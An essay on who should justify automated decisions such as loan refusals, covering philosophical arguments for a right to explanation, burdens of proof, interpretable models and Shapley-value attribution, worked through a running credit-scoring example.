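# Who must justify an algorithmic decision: the system, its designers, or the people who investigate the world it describes

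## What has to be justified, and by whom

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that an organisation bases wholly or partly on the output of software. Lenders use such software to score applicants, benefit agencies use it to flag claims, and hospitals use it to rank patients. Much of it comes from machine learning. Programmers run a procedure over a large set of past cases to find statistical relations that help predict the outcomes of new ones, rather than writing the rules by hand.

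People who lose by an algorithmic decision tend to ask why, and it is not settled who should answer. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) notes that French and European law require explainable decisions without clearly defining the term, and that it makes little sense to talk about explainability before determining who must explain. The system itself might give intelligible reasons. Its designers and the organisation that uses it might defend their choices. Or investigators (scientists, auditors, journalists, officials) might find out why the patterns in the data hold.

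### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The lender's model gives her a 14% chance of default, that is, of failing to repay. The lender refuses everyone above 10%, so it refuses her. One of the inputs that counted against her is how long she took to fill in the application form. She asks why, and her one word covers at least four questions:

- Which inputs moved her score?
- Why does form-filling time predict default at all?
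- Why does the lender predict default from these data, and why does it refuse at 10%?
- Are the facts about her right, and should the rule apply to her?

The question about inputs is for the system to answer, because the answer depends only on the model and the applicant's data. The answer might start from the average applicant's score of 6%, add 3 points for her existing debts and 5 for the minutes she spent on the form, and arrive at 14%. Computer scientists call this division of a score among the inputs an attribution. Discoveries about borrowers or forms could not make it a more or less accurate description of the model.

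For the same reason, an attribution does not help explain why slow form-filling predicts default. The model contains a statistical relation between the two but nothing about where it comes from. *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) describes standard supervised learning, which learns from past cases with known outcomes, as a search for reliable associations with no concern for causal reasoning. Slow applicants might have finances so disordered that they have to hunt for every figure, or they might be reading the form in a second language. Or the pattern might come from one bad month, when the lender's website was slow and the lender happened to be taking on riskier borrowers. If the cause is disordered finances, the input looks fairly sensible. If it is language, the input is a stand-in for national origin, a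 ground on which US credit law forbids discrimination. If it is that one bad month, the input is useless for next year's applicants. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from outside the model, which investigators, whether or not the lender employs them, have to gather by interviewing applicants, checking the website's logs, and seeing whether the pattern survives in new records.

Investigators could finish the study of form-filling without addressing the lender's own choices. Somebody chose default as the model's target, the quantity it predicts. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that a lender might want to minimise defaults, maximise profit, or reach applicants whom other lenders overlook, and that a profit-seeking firm might have its model predict expected profit per applicant instead. Somebody also set the threshold,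 the score at which the lender refuses a loan. A 10% threshold breaks even if a default costs the lender nine times what a repaid loan earns, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. If a default cost only four times what a repaid loan earns, the break-even threshold would be 20% and the woman would have her loan. Studying form-filling can't establish which of these goals a lender ought to have. The designers have to answer for the target, the data and the testing. The decision-maker (the organisation that acts on the output, here the lender) has to answer for the threshold and for using the model at all. Selbst and Barocas want firms to document such choices so that outsiders can examine them.

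Even a well-justified rule can produce a wrong decision about one person. An applicant may have taken an hour over the form because she left to collect her daughter from school, or the debts on her file may belong to somebody with the same name. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes two ways a decision can be mistaken. It can be wrong about the actual outcome (she would have repaid) or about what the information about her warrants (those inputs never supported a refusal). Only the lender can correct its file or make an exception, but she is the one who knows about the school run, and the lender has no occasion to act until she objects. When she does, the lender must justify its decision about her.

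She may need something quite different from an attribution in order to object. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the example of information about the model's uncertainty in a particular case, which is hardly an explanation but can still help someone argue for overturning the result. If the 14% rested on a dozen earlier borrowers who resembled her, she would rather know that than see the breakdown.

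### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of how or why an output came about, while a justification is an argument that a decision, or the rule behind it, is right or at least permissible. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a decision record must preserve, adopts much the same distinction from earlier work.

The loan case shows how a person can have an explanation without a justification. Suppose the lender sends her the full breakdown of her score, 6 plus 3 plus 5. She now knows exactly how the score was calculated, but those numbers give no reason to deny credit to someone who fills in forms slowly. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) begins with a similar applicant, who learns that her credit history was too short and her debts too high for her income. The paper argues that even a perfect explanation can leave her no way to challenge whether the decision was correct.

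The reverse can also happen. Suppose the model is so complex that nobody can tell which inputs moved her score. The lender might still show that about 14 in every 100 past borrowers with her score defaulted, that this rate held for men and women and for young and old, that default did those borrowers lasting harm, and that every simpler model it tried made more mistakes. This is an argument for the rule, possibly a decent one, but it doesn't explain how the model produced her score.

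*The Case Against Explainability* (2023), drawing on the legal scholar Malgieri, treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which would make the lender's argument incomplete. Selbst and Barocas raise a different concern, that predictive accuracy alone is never enough to make a rule acceptable. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) uses an older distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how somebody arrived at a result) and the context of justification (the reasoning that supports it). Górski argues that in consumer credit, only justification can fulfil the promise of a legal right to explanation. These writers disagree about whether a justification must include an explanation, but none of them thinks an explanation is enough to justify a decision.

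*Record Sufficiency* sets out the parts of a full justification using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of an argument. In the loan case, the claim is that the lender should refuse her, and the data are her inputs and her score. The warrant, which licenses the step from data to claim, is the rule that the lender refuses above 10%. Backing supports the warrant, and here it would consist of the lender's authority to set such a rule and its grounds for setting this one. A qualifier states the limits of the claim, and the conditions of rebuttal are the circumstances in which it fails, such as a clock that kept running during the school run. An attribution supplies some of the data and none of the other parts.

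### Secret, inscrutable and nonintuitive models

People who complain that they cannot understand an algorithm may be describing quite different problems. Selbst and Barocas distinguish these problems using a taxonomy adapted from Jenna Burrell.

A model is secret when the people who know about it do not tell applicants that it exists or how it works. Lenders can have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A scoring method may be a valuable trade secret, and if applicants learned that filling in the form slowly lowers their score, they would draft their answers beforehand and type them in quickly. Selbst and Barocas do not consider secrecy peculiar to machine learning, since a human loan officer can also keep her criteria to herself. Disclosure cures secrecy, at least for readers with enough training to understand what the lender discloses.

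Inscrutability survives disclosure. Selbst and Barocas reserve the word for rules so complex, numerous and interdependent that they defy practical inspection. Their test is whether a person can simulate the model, that is, work out in her head what it would do with a given applicant. Four mathematical properties bear on this:

- *Linearity.* In a linear model each extra minute on the form adds the same amount to the score.
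- *Monotonicity.* In a monotonic one, extra minutes may add varying amounts, but they always push the score in the same direction.
- *Continuity.* A continuous model has no sudden jumps, such as a penalty that appears at the twelfth minute.
- *Dimensionality.* This is simply the number of inputs, and nobody can picture the relations among more than three of them on a graph.

This kind of complexity is older than machine learning. Selbst and Barocas cite a real credit-scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in the years after the US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. It gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than 6 months, 30 to those who had lived there for 6 to 17 months, and 27 to those who had lived there for 18 to 41 months. After the first 6 months, applicants could not get 39 points again before they had spent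 seven and a half years at the same address. A person can simulate one input like this with some trouble, but has no hope of simulating several dozen that also interact.

A rule is nonintuitive when people can read it but can't make sense of it. The lender could print on its website that each minute beyond the tenth adds half a percentage point to the estimated risk. Anyone could apply that rule, but few could confidently explain why it works. Selbst and Barocas take a real example from the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who cites a finding that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer. They avoid the word "counterintuitive" because it suggests a result contrary to expectation, and they mean cases where intuition provides no expectation.

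A model can have one of these properties without the others. It may use only sensible inputs, such as income and past repayments, but combine them in ways too complicated to follow, while a rule of one line can be baffling. Requiring causes instead of correlations would not help much, since causal relations in human behaviour, as Selbst and Barocas point out, can be just as complicated and unexpected. In the loan case, secrecy keeps every answer from the applicant, inscrutability makes it hard to break down her score, and nonintuitiveness leaves her wondering about the form. Making the rule readable has to come first, because nobody can ask why a rule holds before they can read it. Selbst and Barocas complain that both the law and the technical work have focused almost entirely on this first step, as if the rest would follow.

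### Who loses when nobody answers

Saying that somebody must justify a decision implies that something happens if they fail to. Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to offer evidence or reasons on a point, from the burden of persuasion, which falls on the party who loses if the point stays unproved. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, illustrate the two with a contract dispute. A plaintiff who claims that a contract exists must first produce some evidence of an offer and an acceptance, and must in the end convince the court that both were more likely than not. If the defendant replies that she was insane when she accepted, she carries both burdens on that point. The judge rules against her at once if she offers no evidence of insanity, and she still loses if she offers some but the evidence on both sides is evenly balanced.

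The burden of persuasion can decide a case on its own, as it did in the litigation that led to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, challenged their district's plan for his schooling. An administrative judge found the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the burden belonged to the district, the same judge called the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the party seeking relief, here the parents. It quoted a standard reason for that default, which is that a plaintiff generally wants to change the present state of affairs and so should bear the risk of failing to prove the case. The Court also remarked that very few cases are so evenly balanced.

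Most disputes over algorithms never reach the point of weighing evidence. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* expects individuals and decision-makers to settle most of them by negotiation, outside the courts. This gives more force to the simpler point in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* that the party with the burden loses if nobody introduces any evidence. The woman had no loan before she applied and has none after the refusal. If she and the lender both do nothing, the refusal stands, and the lender applies the rule about form-filling to the next applicant without anyone having examined it. The burden therefore falls on her by default, although no one decided that it should. If a refusal instead lapsed after thirty days unless the lender defended it, the lender would lose when both sides stayed silent.

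Advice, like silence, can shift the burden of justification unnoticed. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have scored 9% if she had completed the form faster. She may find that useful, but Selbst and Barocas observe that such explanations take the decision as given and shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected, who must adapt to the rule.

### When the stakes are high

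People don't demand a justification for every film recommendation. A decision is high-stakes to the extent that it can do severe harm, is hard to reverse, and leaves the person with no other decision-maker to turn to. Górski reports that EU law treats credit scoring as high-risk because of the severity of its effects, since a score determines access to money and to essential services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications. Reversibility varies more. A lender can approve next month an application it wrongly refused today, though by then the flat may have gone to another tenant. If a hospital wrongly ranks a patient last, the patient may die before the error can be corrected.

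Whether an applicant can turn to another decision-maker depends on facts she cannot see. If ten lenders in town each use their own model, an applicant rejected because of one lender's strange rule about form-filling can spend an afternoon applying to another. But if all ten buy their scores from the same firm, every lender will apply that rule to her.

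## Arguments for and against a duty to give reasons

A refused loan applicant wants reasons because the stakes are high, but that doesn't show that the lender owes her any. Explanations cost money, take staff away from other work and can reveal trade secrets, so a duty to provide them needs an argument. Philosophers have based the duty on the applicant's interests, on her consent, and on the power that decision-makers hold. Each basis supports a different kind of explanation, and sometimes entitles different people to it.

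### The interest in standing up for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its schoolteachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position cannot engage in "informed self-advocacy". She means by this the ability to have a say in an institution's rules, to plan one's conduct so as to satisfy them, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Her argument runs as follows:

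1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within powerful institutions that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque rules and decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost, meaning a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.
5. Therefore people have a right to explanations from these decision-makers.

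One objection is that explanations may do no better than the alternatives. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs, and every employer turned him down. None of them explained why, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest mark, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. The leaked score was enough for the complaint, without an explanation from any employer. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have seen what the score meant. Somebody who learns that her credit score cost her a job is unlikely to know that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. This is a good reply, but it also suggests that others lack the advocate Behm had, and Vredenburgh ends up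 requiring free advocates as well as explanations.

She has two kinds of explanation in mind. A normative explanation gives the relevant rules and the main reasons for them, so that people can object to a rule or to how an official applied it. A causal explanation gives the rules and what generally brings about the outcome they reward, so that people can plan. The lender would tell the applicant that it refuses anyone above 10%, which factors weigh most, why it considers this appropriate, and what tends to help borrowers repay. It would not have to reconstruct how the applicant's own score came about.

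Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, shows how much knowing a general rule can help an individual. The software spread a claimant's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a fruit picker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing for the other half and claimed benefits. The software would treat her as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight and calculate that she owed money back. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without any details of how the agency had arrived at their particular notice.

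That rule fits into one sentence, but the rules in a machine-learned model often don't. A short explanation may then leave out what the person needs, and she may not understand an accurate one. Tailoring explanations to each person would cost decision-makers too much. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and providing free experts to help people use it, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

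The premise about cost looks weakest when a rule is nonintuitive. Vredenburgh supposes that decision-makers who can state their rules need only add why the rules are appropriate. But a lender can state that slow form-filling counts against applicants without knowing why slow applicants default. Causal explanations are harder still, and Vredenburgh acknowledges that producing them requires social science. She places the whole duty on decision-makers, but part of it is work for investigators, which a small lender may be unable to do at a tolerable cost.

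### Consent that has to be renewed

A surgeon removes some tissue from a patient, and years later a researcher wants to study it. The patient cannot have given informed consent to the study beforehand, because nobody had thought of it. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, hold that she should be able to veto the new use, and that people who hand over personal data are in much the same position. They state their argument outright:

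1. Informed consent to algorithmic decision-making is incomplete without an assurance of trust, especially when firms put data to new and unpredictable uses.
2. A firm's readiness to explain itself afterwards helps to give that assurance in a way that nothing else does.
3. Therefore a right to explanation after the event uniquely helps to complete informed consent.

Kim and Routledge follow the philosopher Onora O'Neill on trust. She points out that we often trust others to play by the rules without supposing that they wish us well. It is reasonable to trust a firm in this sense if there is evidence that it will answer for breaking the rules.

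The argument gives people whom a firm has harmed or wronged a right to a remedial explanation. When Jamie Hansson and her husband applied for the Apple Card in 2019, he received a credit limit twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, said it did not base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge think she deserved an explanation of what had happened in her case. Without one, nobody could tell who had to put things right, and an apology would have been empty.

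They also defend a right to an updating explanation, which people can claim without having suffered any harm. People should adjust their trust to the evidence, so they need to hear from time to time what a firm has done with their data. Otherwise someone the firm has harmed might never find out. The right extends even to people the firm makes no decisions about. A person who picks out the traffic lights in a reCAPTCHA puzzle to prove she is human may be helping to train an image-recognition system for military drones, and on this view she is entitled to know.

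Kim and Routledge use a simple linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to show why a general explanation may not be enough. For example, a lender's model might give existing debts a weight of 0.8 and shortness of credit history a weight of 0.3, with both inputs rescaled so that the average applicant scores 0. A general explanation would name debts as the more important factor. But an applicant might have debts barely above average, at 0.1, and an unusually short credit history, at 3. Her debts would add 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to her risk score, and her short history would add 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Her history would matter about eleven times as much as her debts, so she would need a specific explanation too.

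The word "uniquely" is too strong. Kim and Routledge later call readiness to explain a fitting sign of trustworthiness, though perhaps not the only one, and a clean report from an independent auditor would surely be another. A more serious limit is that the argument depends on consent. Kim and Routledge concede that a right to explanation loses much of its basis wherever an organisation may properly act without consent. Tax offices, criminal courts and child protection agencies all act this way, and they make some of the gravest decisions people face.

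### What those who govern owe the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, does not rely on consent, even for private firms. He thinks that agreeing to a platform's terms carries little moral weight when the only alternative is to leave the digital world, and that one person's data support inferences about others who never agreed to anything. He begins with power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. His argument can be set out like this:

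1. Except perhaps where some extremely valuable goal requires it, people may govern others only if they follow proper procedures and have the right to govern.
2. Both conditions depend on publicity, which means that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether the conditions hold.
3. Members of the community can tell only if those who govern are able to explain how decisions come about and who makes them.
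4. Therefore those who govern by means of algorithms must be able to explain their decisions to the community.

Lazar supports the premise about publicity with a story. A town has a computer pick 100 residents at random to serve as litter constables, notifies only those residents, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up a wrapper that somebody else dropped. You can't check her authority, and Lazar concludes that she has none, because the town tried to confer it and failed. The story proves less than he needs, because a badge and a published list of names would solve the problem without explaining any decision. The case for explanations comes instead from what Lazar counts as proper procedure, which includes applying known rules, relying on suitable evidence and treating like cases alike, none of which citizens can check from a list of names.

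For the same reason, his duty does not require a technical account of a model's inner workings. Citizens need to know which rules the system applies, what data its designers trained it on, whether a trivial change in the inputs would have reversed the result, which value judgements the designers made, and who authorised them. Those who govern must be able to produce an explanation on demand, usually for the system as a whole, but they do not have to send one with every decision. The community may have a complaint even when the person concerned has none, because an official can make the right decision without having the authority to make it.

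The public has a particular stake in widely used software. Risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, inform pretrial detention decisions in several parts of the United States. Lazar notes that people could previously influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once only through legislatures and courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS can now do so by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

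A single lender with many competitors hardly governs anyone, so Lazar's argument barely applies to the woman's loan. It applies much more strongly to a firm whose scores every lender uses. It is less clear how the argument applies to outsiders. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of those it identified. Pamuk writes in *Beyond Transparency* that 1,400 revocations were reported in the first month and a half, and that the students saw neither evidence nor grounds. On Lazar's account, a government owes reasons primarily to the political community in whose name it acts. The students have a claim too, since the policy restricts their freedom, but Vredenburgh's argument accounts for it more directly, because they are the ones who have to answer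 the accusation.

Vredenburgh and Lazar both say a fair amount about what an explanation should contain, so Pamuk is too harsh in complaining that they show why governments must explain themselves without asking what makes an explanation good. But Pamuk identifies a danger that they underrate. A child protection agency might tell parents which changes, such as moving house or entering treatment, would lower their risk score enough for them to keep their child. The advice would help the parents, but it would also give the agency control over how they live, and they could not question it. Publishing the details of the model would not help them much, because they would depend on experts to interpret it, often from the company that built the system. Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole to the public, including what it optimises and how it spreads benefits and burdens. A duty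 only to tell individuals what to change could strengthen the power that Lazar wants to restrain.

### Results in place of reasons

The philosopher Alex London argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019 that it is misguided to demand an explanation for every automated clinical decision, because many clinical recommendations with strong evidence behind them lack a good one (as summarised by Taylor, 2023, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*). Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for some seventy years before anyone worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Lazar presents the objection as a choice between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that works better for reasons nobody knows, and most patients would choose the second.

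Extending this argument beyond medicine requires two premises. The first is that doctors are right to use a treatment that trials have shown to work, even if its mechanism is unknown. The second is that an algorithm shown to be accurate is like such a treatment in the relevant respects. If both are true, accuracy can justify using the algorithm even when nobody can explain how it works. Few doctors, if any, would reject the first premise, so the argument depends on the second.

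A randomised trial gives a drug to some patients and withholds it from others, so it tests what giving the drug does. A lender that compares its scores with past defaults learns only whether the two match, not what a refusal does to the people refused. Sometimes even that comparison is impossible. Lazar points out that when a judge detains a defendant, nobody can find out whether he would have been rearrested if released. A lender could reduce this problem by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay.

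The comparison also leaves out who benefits. A trial measures benefit to patients, and the patient who takes the drug hopes to share in it. A refused applicant goes without a loan so that the lender can avoid losses. Suppose the woman's score is perfectly accurate, meaning that 14 of every 100 applicants with that score would default. The lender also refuses the other 86, who would have repaid. The score's accuracy shows the lender that the policy is profitable, but it doesn't give those 86 people a reason to accept the policy.

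This reply is right about the loan, but it does not separate medicine from everything else. A refusal may spare some of the 14 a ruinous debt, and hospitals also make decisions at one patient's expense. A surgeon who gives the only available liver to one patient withholds it from another, and even a well-tested survival score does not establish why expected survival should decide who gets it. The important difference is whether a decision is made for a person's benefit or at her expense. The reply also gives no reason to demand a mechanism, since the 86 would be no better off if researchers discovered tomorrow why slow form-fillers default. They can reasonably ask for an argument that it is fair to make them bear the burden, which means a defence of the target and the threshold. London's point is therefore a sound objection to a general duty to explain mechanisms, but not to the duty to justify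 decisions.

Taylor goes further towards judging by results. She argues that people want explanations so that they can check fairness, keep control over their own lives and detect wider social harm. Often they need only a difference-maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. But suppose a lender tells an applicant that her short loan history made the difference. She may wonder whether loan history matters because it shows how people handle credit, or only because it goes with being well off. Now she wants a reason, and Taylor doubts that she can have one, because software has no reasons of its own. Complex systems may not yield even reliable difference-makers. And if institutions had to supply reasons for their decisions, they would face far more scrutiny than bank managers and actuaries have. Taylor recommends that we instead evaluate how automated decisions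 affect people.

The comparison with a cloud suits the model but not the lender, whose staff chose to predict default and to keep loan history among the inputs. Taylor answers that companies tend to hide their reasons too. But a company's secrecy is a policy that lawmakers could end, and if we stopped asking secretive companies for reasons, we would reward the ones that disclose least. Taylor also admits that she has yet to show how information about outcomes would protect individual autonomy. The woman might learn from lending figures that a lender refuses too many poor applicants, but she could not learn whether it had confused her file with somebody else's.

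### Whether we ask more of machines than of people

John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether people hold algorithms to a double standard. In Lazar's version of the objection, we never really know why human beings decide as they do, and the reasons they give are often rationalisations. A loan officer may say he rejected an applicant because of her debts when his real reason was her accent. If we tolerate this in loan officers, it seems unfair to demand better of software.

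Lazar replies that the explanations he has in mind don't require access to anyone's private thoughts. A bank can show what procedure its officer followed, what evidence he used, what rationale he gave, and whether he treated similar applicants alike. A bank that uses a model can answer the same questions, so asking them of both involves no double standard. The reply holds for an institution's procedures, but it doesn't show that an explanation of a particular score is faithful, which is a separate problem about the methods that produce such explanations.

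People do not owe one another reasons for everything. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, find that society generally expects a decision-maker to explain when the decision affects somebody else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect one. A decision-maker can arouse suspicion by relying on an irrelevant input, as when a surgeon postpones an urgent operation because of the phase of the moon, by treating two apparently identical people differently, or by having something to gain.

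US law follows this pattern unevenly. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a badly designed product, regardless of how the manufacturer arrived at the design. Divorce once required proof of a wrong such as adultery or desertion, but California dropped this requirement in 1969, and every other state now also allows divorce without such proof. Government agencies must publicly explain a new policy, but courts usually presume that an agency's individual decisions under the policy are correct.

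Juries are a hard case for the view that grave decisions always require reasons. An American jury can ordinarily convict a defendant of murder without explaining why. But the trial has other safeguards. Jurors hear the evidence in open court, both sides can object to prospective jurors, and the jury disbands after the verdict, so its prejudices do not carry over to the next defendant. A scoring model may apply the same mistaken rule to thousands of applicants for years, without any public hearing. Juries show that other safeguards can sometimes replace reasons, but they do little to justify an organisation that provides neither reasons nor such safeguards.

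Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to a similar standard of explanation as people for now. Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than human beings. One reason to ask more of them is that a single company's design choice can affect decisions across a country. Vredenburgh argues that software also makes some explanations easier to produce, so decision-makers have less excuse for withholding them. Pamuk adds that automation removes the official to whom a person could have argued their case. These considerations would apply just as well to a bank that made ten thousand clerks follow a secret rulebook. They justify stricter demands on any organisation that applies hidden rules on a large scale, whether it uses clerks or software.

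### Rules that people could game

A lender might accept all of this and still object that its score predicts repayment only while applicants don't know how to raise it. If the score rewarded filling in the form quickly, for example, an applicant could raise it by rehearsing the form, without becoming any more likely to repay.

Vredenburgh's answer is to tell people about causes rather than proxies. A university ranking might use recreational facilities as a proxy for student welfare, and a university that built a gym to rise in the ranking might leave its students no better off. If the explanation described what improves welfare, universities that acted on it would help their students. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns what helps people repay can become a safer borrower. But this solves the problem only if the score responds to those causes. If the score rewards fast typing, an applicant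 who puts her finances in order but types slowly may lose to someone who has only practised filling in the form. Designers would therefore have to choose inputs that people can't easily improve without also improving their chances of repaying.

Lazar accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, for instance in search engines, where businesses would exploit knowledge of the ranking method. But he argues that decision-makers can explain such systems in confidence to the public's representatives, as he thinks armed forces should do when they use AI against an adversary. This preserves public oversight but gives the individual no explanation. A tax office that uses software to choose which returns to inspect, for example, has good reason to hide the selection rule from taxpayers, and can show it to a parliamentary committee instead. If an inspection then leads to a demand for money, the office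 has to tell the taxpayer what income it believes she left out, and it can do so without revealing why it selected her return. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to keep some selection rules confidential, but a much weaker reason to withhold the grounds of a final decision from the person it affects.

### Which decisions call for reasons

Vredenburgh's right does not apply when little is at stake. When an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people have no opportunity to learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits people compete for, such as jobs, she allows more abstract explanations, as long as they leave the competitors equally well placed. An applicant for a loan also needs a personal explanation from any one lender less if lenders use many different scoring models.

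London's argument adds a question missing from this test, which is whether the organisation makes the decision in the person's interest or against it. A patient choosing a treatment mainly needs evidence that it helps people like her, and can do without knowing how it works. The refused applicant needs more. The lender should tell her the rule, the main facts about her that it relied on, and why it thinks the rule is fair to people who would have repaid. It can meet that duty without a theory of how people fill in forms, although one can still ask whether it should rely on a pattern that nobody understands.

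An applicant who is refused a loan should not have to show that something went wrong before she is given reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues are right that people usually demand explanations when they suspect a mistake, but an applicant who knows nothing about the rule or her file has no way to suspect one. It makes more sense for the lender to give every refused applicant the basic reasons, and to answer more detailed questions when she, or someone studying its lending figures, finds signs of error or unfairness.

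An organisation that governs people owes the public an account of the whole system, in addition to whatever it owes each individual. This duty covers the State Department's visa policy and COMPAS, and it would cover a scoring firm that every lender relied on. Officials and executives have to give that account because they chose the system and can change it.

Vredenburgh observes that explaining to someone why an agency stopped her benefits will not help her get them back unless she can appeal, and that a right of appeal is of little use if she cannot tell whether she has grounds. Vredenburgh also warns against treating explanation as the remedy for every complaint. For example, if people need expert coaching to win one of a handful of places, it may be better to create more places.

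## Reasons produced by the system itself

A lender that has to give a refused applicant reasons can try four ways of getting them from the software that scored her. It can use a model simple enough for people to read. It can keep a complex model and run a second program that divides her score among the inputs. It can instead run a program that searches for a change in her data that would have reversed the refusal. If the software is a language model, the lender can prompt it for an explanation. In each case the applicant needs the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it identifies what drove the output.

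### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, whose own rules serve as the explanation, instead of trying to explain complex ones. One of her examples is a rule that predicts rearrest within two years for any defendant with more than three prior offences, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors. Rudin reports that this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Defendants can apply the rule to themselves in a few seconds and check whether the court has counted their offences correctly.

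Rudin distrusts explanations of complex models because they often come from a simpler stand-in that imitates the model. A stand-in that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary, but if it matches in only nine cases out of ten, some people will receive an explanation of a decision the model did not make, and they won't be able to tell. This is a good argument against imitations, but it doesn't apply to every statement about a complex model. A lender can tell an applicant that its model would have approved her if she had made two fewer late payments, and can confirm this by running the model again. That statement is exactly true, although it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

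Rudin also claims that organisations lose little accuracy by giving up complex models. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as income or the number of missed payments, she finds that simple models usually predict about as well if analysts prepare the data carefully. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) states the more common view that complex models such as deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy. Both views can be true if the gains come mostly from images and text, where each input is a pixel or a word. Rudin adds that many different models tend to fit the same data about equally well, and that a large set of good models probably includes a readable one.

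Before a lender can justifiably say that it needs a complex model, somebody has to build both that model and a readable one and compare them. The result matters to applicants as well as to the lender. Suppose the complex model refused 40 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, and the best readable model refused 50. Using the readable model would then deny loans to ten more of those people so that everyone could read the rule. Some applicants might accept the extra refusals for that reason, and others would not.

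A rule can be readable and still be bad. The rearrest rule treats a 19-year-old man more harshly than a 19-year-old woman with the same record. He can see at once what to object to, which is an advantage over COMPAS. But to show that his sex should not count, he needs an argument from outside the rule.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

The best-known method of attribution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among partners who contribute different amounts. Each partner receives the average of what they would add on joining, taken over every order in which the partners could join. SHAP, a program that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats the inputs as the partners and the score as the proceeds.

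Imagine that the lender's model has only two inputs, late payments and the time an applicant takes over the form. The average score is 6%. With only the woman's late payments filled in, the score is 9%. With only her form time filled in, it is 8%, and with both it is 14%. The two inputs can enter in two orders:

| Order | Added by late payments | Added by form time |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 9 − 6 = 3 | 14 − 9 = 5 |
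| Form time first | 14 − 8 = 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Late payments therefore receive ((9 − 6) + (14 − 8)) / 2 = 4.5 points and form time receives ((8 − 6) + (14 − 9)) / 2 = 3.5. These add up to the 8-point difference between the average score and hers.

The order matters so much because the inputs interact. Separately they add 3 and 2 points, but together they add 8, perhaps because the model penalises slowness more heavily in people who have paid late. Shapley's method splits the extra 3 points equally. The equal split follows from conditions he thought a fair division should meet, such as giving the same share to partners who always add the same amount. Those conditions are reasonable, but they concern fairness between inputs and have no bearing on whether the lender has treated the applicant fairly.

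Real models have more inputs, and just twenty can be present or absent in 1,048,576 combinations, so programs usually estimate the averages or take shortcuts. Programmers also have to decide what leaving out an input means, since most models can't run with a blank. They commonly fill the gap with values from other applicants and average the resulting scores. Several of the method's failures come from this step.

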